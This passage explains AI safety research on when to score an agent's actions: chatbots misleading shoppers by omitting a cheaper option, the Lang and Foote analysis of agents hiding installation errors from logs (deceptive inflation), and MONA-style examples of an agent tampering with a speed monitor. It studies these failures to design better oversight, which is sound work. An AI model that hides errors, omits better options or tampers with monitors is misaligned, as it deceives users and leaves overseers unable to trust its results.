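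These results mostly come from what Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, in which customers learn about the option they chose but not about the others. A chatbot can still deceive them by leaving out a better option. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, but nothing about the purchase revealed the cheaper model. The purchase scored 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1. Full ("oracle") hindsight, which also reveals the other options, would expose the omission, but people rarely get it.

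#### The same chatbots with real people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for a shopping study with ten scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

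| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost identical ratings before the outcome was known, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that gave better advice. These early ratings had no detectable relationship to true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but they did have one for the other chatbot.

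The study is good evidence that when a chatbot has all the facts, people can't tell good advice from bad at the end of the conversation. It doesn't show how hindsight works over longer periods, because the typical participant finished in about five minutes and nobody bought a television and used it.

### Complete runs that the evaluator sees only in part

Waiting until a run is over doesn't ensure that the evaluator knows what happened in it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who compare complete trajectories but see only part of each one, such as a log file. The evaluator guesses the rest and rates the run by the return it probably had. Training then maximises this apparent return instead of the true one. For each run, they define

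overestimation error = max(0, apparent return − true return)
underestimation error = max(0, true return − apparent return).

An agent shows deceptive inflation if, compared with a reference policy, its runs look better on average and the evaluator overestimates them more. It shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates its runs less than the reference policy's, but the agent's true return is lower because it gave up real value to show the evaluator how well it did.

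In an example of deceptive inflation adapted from the paper, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and now tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. The attempt works half the time, bringing the total to 11. If it fails and the error appears in the log, the total is −4. The agent can also keep errors out of the log, but then a failure brings the total to −5, because the user dislikes not being told. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried (a total of 1) or hid a failure (−5), so the run appears to be worth −2. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5 on average, but is really worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3.

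To illustrate overjustification, suppose the agent has installed Python and now tries to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The installation also succeeds half the time. Success adds 5 points and failure subtracts 1. Failures appear in the log, but successes normally do not. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that an installation worked but loses 1 point because the user finds the long log annoying. The evaluator thinks a silent log means success only 10% of the time, so a silent success appears to be worth 0.5 points. Normal logging therefore appears to be worth (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25 points on average, though its true value is (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

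| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Installs NumPy with normal logging | 2.0 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In both examples, training on apparent value picks the worse option. Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best, provided that what the evaluator sees is fixed by what happened. The reason is that, on average,

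apparent return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error.

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly optimal policy, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both.

Making the evaluator more suspicious solves only part of the problem. If the evaluator believed there was more than a five-in-six chance that a silent log concealed a CUDA failure, the agent would do better to show its errors. But if CUDA rarely installed successfully and the best choice was not to try installing it, the same suspicion would lead the agent to try anyway, with errors visible, just to prove it had hidden nothing.

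Lang and colleagues also built the evaluator's beliefs into the learning algorithm. In three of four test cases, the agent then found the truly optimal policy, which the standard method missed every time. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the agent could not learn from any amount of feedback how the user valued each of these two outcomes. The method also requires knowing what the evaluator believes, which a developer would usually have to guess.

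### Each kind of feedback removes a different incentive

Judging an action before or after its consequences are known can give an agent a bad incentive either way. Farquhar and colleagues say that an overseer's approval should not depend on an action's actual consequences, because if it did, an agent could gain by arranging consequences that score well. Liang and colleagues say that evaluators should see the consequences, because otherwise an agent can gain by misleading them about what to expect.

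Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow website, and a manager scores its plan. (The numbers are made up.)

| What the agent does | Score from reading the plan | Score from the speed monitor a month later | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the slow database queries | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Promises a redesign and delivers little | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Changes what the monitor measures | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

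A manager who scores the plan in advance rewards the empty promise. A manager who waits for the monitor rewards tampering with it. The path from the plan to the score is different in each case:

plan → manager's expectations → score
plan → speed monitor → score.

When an action is scored in advance, its effect on the monitor can't change the score. This protects against tampering even though this manager mistakes the trick for routine maintenance and gives it 0.5. When the action is scored a month later, the manager's expectations no longer determine the score, so the empty promise earns only 0.2.

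Adding the two scores favours the tampering, which gets 1.45 against 1.4 for the fix and 1.1 for the empty promise. The manager could instead reject any plan that scores below 0.5 in advance and choose among the rest by results, but the tampering would pass and then win. Taking the lower of the two scores does favour the fix, which gets 0.7 against 0.5 for the tampering and 0.2 for the promise. But a less obvious form of tampering, scored at 0.75 in advance, would beat it. Once real results count towards the score, the agent can again gain from tricks that nobody recognises, so the designer has given up part of MONA's protection.

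#### Simulated outcomes that the agent can't influence

Hindsight simulation lies between these positions. The chatbot can't affect the facts about the products, but this path remains:

answer → simulated customer's decision → outcome → score.

In MONA's loan task, a similar path through an unchanging model caused the hack to reappear. The path does less harm in the shopping task because a fixed product table, which the chatbot can't edit, determines whether a purchase was good. The designer wants the chatbot to persuade the customer to buy the right television. The path becomes dangerous if the measure of a good outcome has a flaw that the agent can steer people towards, as with the dishwasher.

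The two approaches therefore work best together when the agent can't change the facts that determine the outcome and doesn't write the record that the evaluator reads. Product specifications and past exam questions meet both conditions. A live website doesn't if the agent can edit its monitor, and neither does an installation if the agent controls its log.

Another advantage of simulations over real outcomes is that they can be run many times. Suppose one treatment works 90% of the time and another works 70% of the time. If each is tried on one patient, the results are the same in 66% of cases, and the worse treatment looks better in another 7%. Averaging over many simulated patients removes most of the effect of luck, but not any error in the simulator.

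#### Using hindsight to improve predictions

Recent methods for training agents make more use of consequences. In *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model scores a recorded action given the environment's response, for example that the agent picked up the apple. MONA excludes this kind of feedback.

*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) argues that feedback based only on results ignores what the agent believed when it acted. A failed run gets the same label whether the agent expected success or failure. The method therefore also records whether the agent expected success, expected failure or was unsure. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) has a model predict what knowledge a task may require or what may go wrong. It then trains those predictions using a version of the model that has also seen information from the finished run.

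Both methods improve the agent's foresight, but a developer could train an overseer in a similar way. The overseer would practise on finished cases, learn which plans had worked, and then score new plans without seeing their results. The agent could not change the score by changing the outcome of its plan. But if earlier agents had gamed the measurements in the practice cases, the overseer, like the model trained on past complaint counts, would learn to reward gaming.

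### How long to wait, and what waiting costs

Hindsight only helps if the evaluator looks far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove a bound for evaluators who see N steps of consequences. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9, the largest possible total is 10, and the bound is 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. These low bounds are reassuring only when distant consequences matter less. With γ at 0.99, the bound after 50 steps is still about 60, out of a possible 100. When most of the harm comes late, as with smoking, an evaluator who judges too soon may reward the behaviour that causes it.

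Waiting for real consequences also means letting them happen. Suppose a chatbot gives medical advice to 1,000 people a day, 1% of them suffer permanent harm, and the harm takes 90 days to appear. By the time the first bad rating arrives, 900 people have received advice that will harm them. A reviewer who checked the advice before it was sent and stopped only half of the harmful cases would reduce this to 450. Training on the bad ratings could improve later advice, but it couldn't undo the harm. If an agent's action puts it beyond human control, there may be no later training.

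Simulation avoids the wait, but a simulated outcome is still a prediction. When nobody can safely try an action, the designer has to choose who predicts its consequences and how much the agent can influence the prediction. A separate model could make the prediction before the action happens, using the proposed action and independently checked facts but not the agent's arguments. This meets Farquhar and colleagues' requirement that real consequences never affect the score, and Liang and colleagues' requirement that the agent's claims not influence the prediction. However, the predictor may reject a good plan because it lacks the agent's explanation, or approve a harmful one because it lacks a fact that nobody thought to check.
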